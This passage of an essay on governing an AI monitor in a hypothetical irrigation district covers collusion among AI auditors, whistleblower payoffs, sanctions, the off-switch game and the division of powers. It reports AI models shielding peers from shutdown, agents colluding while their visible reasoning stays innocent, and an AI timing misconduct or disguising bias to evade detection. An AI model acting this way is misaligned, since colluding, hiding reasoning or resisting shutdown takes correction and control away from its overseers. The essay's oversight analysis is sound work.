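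Idowu and colleagues describe collusion as several parties coordinating to depart from the rules and gain at the expense of others. Protecting a peer in a staged task falls short of this, because in these tests the peer neither did nor promised anything, and the model had no obvious gain. Another AI model scored several of the behaviours, and neither research team has established why they occur.

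A more worrying example comes from outside the laboratory. According to *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face organised themselves and acted to help one another, both without permission. This is closer to collusion because several agents acted together.

An auditor that goes easy on a colleague is a problem for the households even if the two AIs have no deal. The district could leave the monitor's name and history out of the files it sends to auditors, and not tell them what will happen if they find a fault. This should help with models like those Potter and colleagues tested, but a superintelligence would probably guess whose work it was reading.

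### How cartels break

Cartels are groups of companies that secretly agree to fix prices or divide up a market. One of the best tools regulators have for breaking them up is leniency for the first member to confess, which makes every member wonder whether another will confess first. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck manufacturers 2.93 billion euros for coordinating prices. MAN, which had revealed the cartel, avoided its entire fine of about 1.2 billion euros. Other members got smaller reductions, depending on when and how much they cooperated.

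Idowu and colleagues consider how this and other methods could apply to AI. Authorities protect employees who report a cartel, and in some countries pay them a share of the fines. The equivalent would be a bounty for an AI that reports another. Regulators rotate staff so that nobody grows too close to the companies they oversee, and a platform could likewise keep changing its auditors and their partners. Separation means the people who build or operate an AI don't control the system that checks it. In the district, the monitor's supplier should therefore have no say over the auditors, whose reports should not pass through the monitor.

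A new competitor can also disrupt an arrangement in which firms avoid competing with each other. Three French mobile phone companies had avoided offering cheap plans until a fourth entered the market in 2012, and then all three launched low-cost brands. The district could regularly bring in an auditor that had never worked with the others.

Warning AI agents that they will be monitored seems to do little on its own to prevent collusion. In an experiment described in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), such warnings generally reduced collusion only marginally. When agents had been implicitly prompted to collude and were told that their thoughts would be monitored, they colluded significantly more, yet their written reasoning looked about as innocent as before.

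Some collusion also involves no one who could confess to it. Idowu and colleagues cite simulations in which simple pricing programs learned to keep prices high without communicating. Such a program may have nothing in it that corresponds to knowing about a scheme, so offering it leniency would have no effect.

### When informing pays, and when it doesn't

Suppose the monitor is favouring one household, and two AI auditors, A and B, know about it. If both stay silent, each gains 10 a season, measured in whatever it values. The district offers 15 to the first auditor to report the scheme and imposes a penalty of 40 on the other. If both report it, each has an even chance of being first, so each averages −12.5.

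| | B stays silent | B informs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A stays silent | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets −40, B gets 15 |
| A informs | A gets 15, B gets −40 | A gets −12.5, B gets −12.5 |

A does better by informing, whatever B does. If B stays silent, A gets 15 instead of 10, and if B informs, A loses 12.5 instead of 40. B is in the same position, so both inform, even though each would have done better if both had stayed silent.

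The incentive to inform can disappear if the two auditors expect to work together again. Suppose that after each season there is a 90 per cent chance that they will, and that informing ends the scheme for good. If both always stay silent, each can expect 10 + 9 + 8.1 and so on, which adds up to 100, compared with only 15 from informing. With these payoffs, silence can be the better choice whenever the chance of another season is above one in three.

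The district could raise the reward to 110, but if the penalty stayed at 40, the auditors could profit by taking turns misbehaving and informing on each other. Each round would earn the pair 70. Idowu and colleagues warn of this kind of abuse. A penalty larger than the reward would prevent it, because the pair would lose on every round.

Rotating the auditors is cheaper. If the district draws two auditors by lot each season from a pool of ten, the same pair has only a one in 45 chance of being drawn next time. Staying silent is then worth about 10.2 to an auditor, so a reward of 15 is enough. But this fails if the rest of the pool learns who informed and later refuses to cooperate with that auditor. The district could promise to compensate an informer for any losses from this retaliation. Idowu and colleagues describe a similar guarantee for pricing programs. In theory the guarantee never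 has to be paid, because the offer alone breaks up the cartel.

The ten auditors must also be different models. If A and B are copies of each other, A can expect B to make the same choice it does. A then has to compare only both staying silent, which gives it 10, with both informing, which gives it −12.5, so silence is better.

The scheme can also fail if the auditors share an aim, even to a small degree. Suppose A cares about B's gains and losses a tenth as much as its own. If B stays silent, informing is worth 15 − 4 = 11 to A, and silence is worth 10 + 1 = 11. If A cares about B any more than this, it will stay silent as long as it expects B to do the same.

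Heavier penalties make the problem worse, because they give A more reason to protect B. With a penalty of 120, A would protect B even if it cared about B only about 4 per cent as much as about itself. With a penalty of 20, it would have to care about 17 per cent as much. In the experiments by Potter and colleagues, an honest report meant shutting the other AI down, which is about as heavy as a penalty can be. The district might get more honest reports if the first consequence of being exposed were mild, as Ostrom found with human offenders. To prevent abuse, it would also have to keep the reward low, and low rewards work only if the auditors rarely expect to meet again, so the district would need to rotate them frequently.

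### Reports that farmers can check

A reward for informing also gives auditors a reason to make false accusations. The district could give the reward only when the auditor points to something a farmer can verify, such as a buried pipe that the monitor left out of its reports. But if an auditor reports that the others helped the monitor distort a drought forecast, the farmers may be unable to check. Similar verdicts from the other auditors would be weak evidence of collusion, because honest auditors with the same blind spots would also agree.

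The district could test its auditors by secretly instructing one of them to propose to the others that they hide a fault, then checking which of them report the proposal. As with planted thefts, an auditor that recognised the test might report this proposal but accept a real one.

An exposed auditor must also be unable to return under another name. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer can alter a model slightly and release it as a new one with a clean record. Brin's registration scheme would help if the penalty fell on whoever ran the AI as well as the AI itself. The district could ban the supplier for several seasons, whatever it called its next model.

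Leniency worked against the truck manufacturers because they could not stop the Commission from fining them or from keeping its promise to MAN. An auditor in the district would need to be just as confident that the households could protect and reward it. If the monitor can close the gates of anyone who acts against it, the auditor may reasonably doubt that the households can do so.

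## Dismissing a monitor that holds the power to enforce

Suppose an auditor informs on the monitor, and the farmers dig where the auditor told them to and find a hidden pipe. In Valencia, a ditch-rider who had concealed the theft could lose his job, but the AI in the irrigation district could close the gate of anyone who votes to dismiss it.

### A ladder of sanctions for an AI

The district could start with small penalties, as Ostrom's users did with one another. In *Deliberative Curation*, Johnson (2026) designed a scale of penalties for AI agents that maintain a shared store of knowledge. An agent that breaks the rules gets a warning, then a limit on how fast it can contribute, then a suspension of some privileges and finally a ban. The scale penalizes coordinating with other agents more heavily than contributing bad content. A scale for the canal might have five steps.

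| Step | What the district does | What this achieves even if the AI doesn't care |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public correction | Announces the error at the weekly hearing and refunds the fines | Households learn to doubt similar decisions |
| More checks | Has auditors redo half of the AI's decisions instead of a fifth | More errors come to light |
| Narrower powers | Lets the AI report breaches but not close gates | Errors do less damage |
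| Suspension | Runs the canal by hand while engineers look for the fault | The AI makes no errors in the meantime |
| Replacement | Hires a different model from another supplier | The old model's faults go, though new ones may come |

Johnson designed the scale of sanctions for agents that may not care about being punished. Many keep no memory between tasks, so an agent may not know that the system punished it earlier. The system therefore has to enforce each restriction itself, which contains the damage whether or not the penalty deters the agent. At the higher levels, it also notifies the agent's operator, who can pause and repair the agent. Johnson tested other parts of the design in a simulation with 100 agents, but the simulation never used the sanctions, so there is no evidence yet that they work.

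An AI with a perfect memory may be no easier to deter. If the district deletes the copy that runs the gates, the supplier can install an identical one within the hour. An AI that wants a particular household to prosper loses nothing by being replaced this way, because the new copy will favour the same household. Dismissing a guard works partly because the next guard is a different person, and the district gets that benefit only if it changes the model.

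Ostrom's users also kept first penalties mild because the offender was usually a reliable neighbour having a bad week. That reason doesn't apply to the AI, because a software fault recurs whenever the same circumstances do. Suppose the AI misreads a type of meter that 120 of the 1,000 households own. After the first household proves its error, the AI will still make the same error against the other 119. The district should therefore set the penalty by how many decisions share the fault, not by how many errors households have proved, and stop the AI from closing any of those 120 households' gates. Other districts that use the same model should do the same.

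Johnson's system treats random errors as a sign of a bug and consistent bias as a sign of bad intent. An agent that makes random errors goes into quarantine for a limited time, with less influence but no mark against it. This test should work on crude cheats, but a superintelligence that wanted to shield one household could overlook a few thefts by others as well, so that its errors looked random.

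The harm done by suspending the AI depends on the season. Suppose running the canal by hand wastes 15 per cent of the water. Households could put up with that for two weeks in May, but in August it might kill the crops at the far end of the canal. An AI that planned ahead would save its worst conduct for August, when the threat to suspend it is least believable. The district could make the threat more believable by suspending the AI on a tenth of the canal at a time, which would waste only about 1.5 per cent of the water.

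### When an AI gains by letting people stop it

Suspension also requires the AI to give up control of the gates. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to refuse, since it can't achieve the goal while it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) looks for conditions under which an AI would want to leave its off switch working.

In their game, a robot is considering an action that would be worth *U* to a person. It can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch. It can propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. The robot wants whatever is best for the person but isn't sure what *U* is.

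A person who never makes mistakes allows the action if *U* is positive and stops it if *U* is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(*U*, 0)], where E stands for the average over everything the robot considers possible. Without the person's decision, the best the robot can do is max(E[*U*], 0). Its gain from waiting is the difference:

E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0)

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot is unsure whether the action will turn out good or bad. The person's decision gives the robot information about what the person wants.

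Suppose the district's AI wants to close a gate. Closing it is worth +10 if the household stole water and −10 if it didn't, and the AI thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the household did. Acting alone is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the farmers decide instead and never make mistakes, they close the gate only when the household is guilty, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, so the AI gains 4 by waiting for them. If the AI is 99 per cent sure of the theft, it gains only 0.1 by waiting. The last column of the table shows what happens if the farmers make the wrong decision 5 per cent of the time.

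| AI's confidence that the household stole | Acts alone | Waits for faultless farmers | Waits for farmers who err 5% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 2.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8.0 | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| 95% | 9.0 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

At 99 per cent, an AI that cares only about the households' welfare does better by ignoring them. With these payoffs, waiting is better only if the farmers are wrong less often than the AI would be, and a superintelligence may rarely believe they are. As an example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

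The result changes if a wrongful closure is much worse than a missed theft. If a wrongful closure ruins a harvest and the loss is 100 instead of 10, an AI that is 99 per cent confident gets 8.9 by acting alone and about 9.4 by waiting. At that confidence, waiting is better once the loss exceeds about 52. So an AI that gave enough weight to irreversible harm would still consult the farmers about the closures that matter most to them.

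Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also show that a robot whose estimate of *U* follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ gains σ²*s* − |μ|*c* by waiting. Here *s* measures how much more readily the person allows an action as its value rises, and *c* is the chance that the person overrules what the robot would have done. If the person's choices have nothing to do with the value of the action, *s* is zero, and the robot can only lose by waiting because it learns nothing from those choices.

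Designers can't solve the problem by making the AI very unsure of itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is most useful when it is exactly as uncertain as the evidence justifies. Adding doubt makes it more willing to wait but less useful, and it loses more usefulness when it has more actions to choose from, as a monitor with 1,000 gates would. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), likewise, a robot that is too sure of what an irrational person wants has less reason to let the person switch it off, while one that is too unsure asks so often that it isn't worth having. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) describes a later version of the game, in which an AI that deals with imperfectly rational people keeps its off switch only if it remains uncertain.

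The game makes two favorable assumptions that might not hold at the canal. The first is that the robot learns what the person wants only from the person's decision. A superintelligence might predict the farmers' verdict, and then it would gain nothing by waiting for it. The second is that the robot aims to do what is best for the person. A monitor that has a different aim has no reason to value the farmers' corrections.

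### A rule instead of a calculation

One reply is that an AI should accept shutdown as a fixed rule instead of calculating each time whether to accept it. In the bottom row of the table, such a rule loses 0.4 per decision if the AI's 99 per cent confidence is accurate. If the AI is really right only 80 per cent of the time, acting alone is worth 6 and waiting is worth 7.5, so the rule gains 1.5. The rule is therefore worth having if there is more than about a one in five chance that the AI is that overconfident. The main argument for a rule is that an overconfident AI can't do this calculation correctly for itself.

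Microsoft took this approach in its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, released in September 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), the company's models must respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut them down. They must not set their own goals, gain extra access, hide traces of their actions from human auditors or carry on after their authorisation expires. Neither the organisation that deploys a model nor its users can override these rules. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* adds that a model must fail a task rather than break the code to complete it. A monitor under this code would have to let a thief go if catching him meant reading files it had no permission to open.

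The code also puts the deploying organisation's policies above a user's instructions. The district would therefore want to deploy the AI itself. If the supplier deployed it, the supplier's policies would outrank the households' wishes on everything the code leaves open.

Microsoft hasn't trained any model on the code yet. It plans to revise the draft after a public consultation and use it from 2027. It calls the code a "north star" and accepts that written objectives alone can't ensure a model behaves as intended, according to NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Publishes 'Humanist AI' Code Of Conduct As Superintelligence Looms*.

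The households have a harder problem because they can't verify that a model has internalised such a rule. Reading the code shows them only what Microsoft wanted. In November, Microsoft (2026) launched a transparency initiative with more than 40 organisations, and acknowledged in the announcement that existing controls can't reveal what happens inside AI models or independently verify models' reports about their own behaviour.

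The district could hold shutdown drills. If the AI resisted one shutdown in 100 at random, there would still be an 82 per cent chance of seeing no resistance in 20 drills. An AI that resisted only when it expected the shutdown to be permanent could pass any number of drills. The drills would at least show whether the farmers can still run the canal without it. A second AI would be a poor choice to carry out the shutdown, since models in experiments have protected other AIs from being shut down.

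The households would do better to rely on something they can inspect. Suppose each gate has a hand wheel, and a lever that disconnects the motor. A farmer can pull the lever, send the motor a signal and see that the gate doesn't move. This shows that the AI can't move that gate, whatever rules it has accepted.

### Public reason and non-domination

Giving the households a lever to stop the AI doesn't settle whether it has any right to govern them while it is running. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) applies theories of legitimate power to a superintelligence that has a limited job and is at least trying to do what human institutions asked. Those institutions can override, suspend or replace it, and must renew its mandate from time to time. Rost finds that this arrangement fails on four of the six dimensions tested, for reasons that better engineering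 wouldn't remove.

| Dimension | What it requires | Rost's verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legitimacy | People have good grounds to accept its authority | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Non-domination | People can contest and control its power over them | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | It does only what more local bodies can't | Fails, but better institutions might help |
| Institutional resilience | Everything else still works if it breaks down | Fails, but better institutions might help |
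| Accountability | It discloses its actions, justifies them and faces sanctions | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Depends on technical progress, though this is open to dispute |

The failure on legitimacy concerns "public reason", the philosopher John Rawls's idea that people in power must justify what they do with reasons that all reasonable citizens can understand and could accept. A syndic who waters the onions before the potatoes can give such a reason, even to a potato farmer. Rost distinguishes two ways an AI might be unable to do this. Its reasoning may be hidden because nobody has the tools to read it, and better tools could fix that. Or people may be unable to follow the reasoning even when they see all of it. A patient reader can follow a 200-page court judgment because the judge's mind works much like the reader's. If a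 superintelligence makes better decisions because it has thoughts that no person can have, it would lose that advantage by restricting itself to reasons people can follow.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a less demanding test, which is whether people do better by following an authority than by relying on their own judgement. To apply it, the farmers would need only the AI's record, not its reasons. Rost considers this the most promising route but points out that the AI affects the record. If it sets every gate, nobody knows how large the harvest would have been without it. Each year, the district could choose one section of the canal at random, let farmers run it, and compare the harvests. The comparison would be fair only if the AI didn't control how much water reached that section.

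"Non-domination" comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit. People are free in this sense only if nobody has the power to interfere with them at will, whether or not anyone uses it. An AI that could close any gate for no reason would dominate the households even if it never closed one wrongly. Pettit's remedy is to give people effective control over whoever holds the power. Reformers can narrow a human institution's mandate or replace its officials. Rost argues that this remedy cannot be applied if the power comes from the gap in ability between the AI and the people.

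Rost thinks both ideas need new theory because both assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. This has always been true, so philosophers have never had to state it, and they have no account of what a justification is when its audience can't follow it, or of what it means to control something far more capable than oneself. Rost suggests that a new theory of non-domination might rely on physical or institutional limits that hold however capable the AI is. The lever on the gate is a small example of such a limit. An AI's intelligence gives it power over a household only through things it can affect, such as a motor, a meter reading or a farmer's opinion, and the district can cut off its access to some of these.

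Rost also expects the gap in ability between a superintelligence and its overseers to weaken disclosure, questioning and dismissal all at once, because each depends on overseers who can judge the work. By contrast, if a central bank explains itself badly, legislators can still question its governor and eventually appoint another.

Rost finds that existing institutions get mixed results on the tests from democratic theory. Central banks do well on accountability, but a secret risk score in American courts does badly on legitimacy. Rost uses these results to answer the possible objection that the tests were bound to fail a ruler nobody can understand. They show that human institutions can pass, but not that any superintelligence could. Rost also calls a gap in ability "radical" once overseers can no longer evaluate the AI well enough for the usual checks to work, so the checks fail almost by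 definition when the gap is radical. The district still has to find out which decisions its overseers can't evaluate well enough.

### Whether an AI can govern another AI

If people can't judge the AI's work, another AI might judge it for them. Sawaf (2026), in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, argues that much of what people call AI governance isn't governance. A football team that referees its own match has no referee, and Sawaf thinks AI companies are in the same position when they set the safety limits for their own models, run the tests and decide whether to go ahead. A system that checks itself can't confirm that its checks are sound, because whatever corrupts its conduct may also corrupt the checks. Even a flawless self-check wouldn't be governance in Sawaf's sense, since nobody else could verify it.

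Sawaf's own proposal doesn't rule out AI overseeing AI, although this argument could lead to the broader claim that such oversight is never governance. The proposal puts a separate "judgment layer" between an AI and its users. This layer examines every instruction and response before it takes effect, and is accountable to public authorities instead of the AI's operator. To keep up, it would presumably have to be an AI too.

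Ostrom's cases test the broader claim well because the people in them governed themselves. Valencia's farmers made the rules, broke them and judged one another's breaches. But a syndic took no part in deciding cases from his own canal, so nobody was his own judge. Valencia and the football match both fit the principle that the judge and the judged must be different parties, and this principle doesn't rule out an AI as judge.

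A different party can still be a poor judge. Sawaf objects to self-checking because the checker and the checked fail together, but models from different companies also fail together. Kohli's panel of nine models was equivalent to only about two independent judges. Sawaf also dismisses self-checking too quickly, since models do catch some of their own errors, and that is useful to a household whatever it is called.

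A second AI helps the district's households govern the canal if they can act on its reports and dismiss both it and the monitor. It then works for them, as a hired auditor would. If the households can do neither, the two AIs run the canal themselves, however carefully they check each other.

The same question applies to Sawaf's judgment layer. Sawaf calls for outsiders to be able to inspect the layer's decisions, but a layer capable of judging a superintelligence at full speed might be as hard to inspect as the superintelligence. It would also be very powerful, because it could block anything that passed between the AI and its users.

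### Dividing detection, judgement and force

Sawaf bases part of the case for separation on James Madison's 1788 argument that the branches of a government should be able to restrain one another. The district could divide the monitor's work in a similar way.

| Power | Who holds it | What the holder can't do alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | The AI | Punish anyone |
| Judgement | A bench of farmers drawn by lot | Close a gate |
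| Force | Elected gatekeepers, who hold the only keys to the gates | Decide whom to punish |

An innocent household now loses its water only if both the AI and the bench make a mistake. If the AI falsely accuses 2.4 households a week and the bench upholds one false accusation in ten, the gatekeepers will wrongly close about one gate a month. If the farmers on the bench usually take the AI's word and uphold nine in ten, the gatekeepers will wrongly close more than two gates a week, and the division will do little more than delay the closures.

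If the canal bank bursts, delay is dangerous, so the AI should be able to close every gate at once. The district could allow this for six hours at a time, after which a clockwork timer on each gate, which the AI can't reset, would disconnect the motor. Rome's Senate similarly used a time limit when it appointed a dictator in a crisis, for at most six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis and resigned within sixteen days. As Rost explains, this arrangement relied on a dictator who was not much more capable than everyone else and who had to live with his fellow citizens afterwards. Modern emergency powers have often outlasted their emergencies. The timer would disconnect the motors whether or not the AI cared what the households thought of it.

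The division of powers might not last, even if nobody sets out to end it. Rost describes the ways a capable authority's job tends to grow, and each could happen on the canal. After five good years, the households might vote to let the AI hear disputes too, because it is quicker than the farmers and makes fewer mistakes. Each vote would be democratic, but after a few the AI would hold all three powers. In a bad drought, it might exceed its mandate and save the harvest, and the households would probably approve afterwards.

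The boundaries between the powers are also vague. An AI that forecasts the water supply largely determines everyone's share, so it can leave a household short without accusing that household of anything or touching its gate. This may be the most serious weakness, because no vote or emergency would draw attention to it. Fixed watering periods like Murcia's would limit the AI's discretion.

Judgement can also become a formality while the rules stay the same. In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consult a computer's score of how likely a defendant was to reoffend, calculated by a secret method, as long as the score didn't determine the sentence. Judges could keep to that limit because they could form their own view of the defendant. Farmers hearing a case about the aquifer may have no view except the AI's. The district could test for this by mixing 20 accusations it knows to be false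 with the real ones over a season. If the farmers upheld 18 of the false ones, they would no longer be judging the accusations for themselves.

To keep the AI's powers from growing by default, the district could have them lapse every January unless two-thirds of the households voted to renew them. Opponents of the AI would then not have to campaign to dismiss it. The district also drains the canal for repairs in January, so going without a monitor would do the least harm that month.

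None of this would stop a superintelligence that could talk the gatekeepers into handing over their keys. Requiring two gatekeepers to agree would help less than it seems, because an argument that persuades one may well persuade the other. The district could forbid the AI to contact the gatekeepers, who would receive only the bench's signed orders. The district would have to arrange this before connecting the AI to the gates, because afterwards it might need the AI's consent to take back any of its power.
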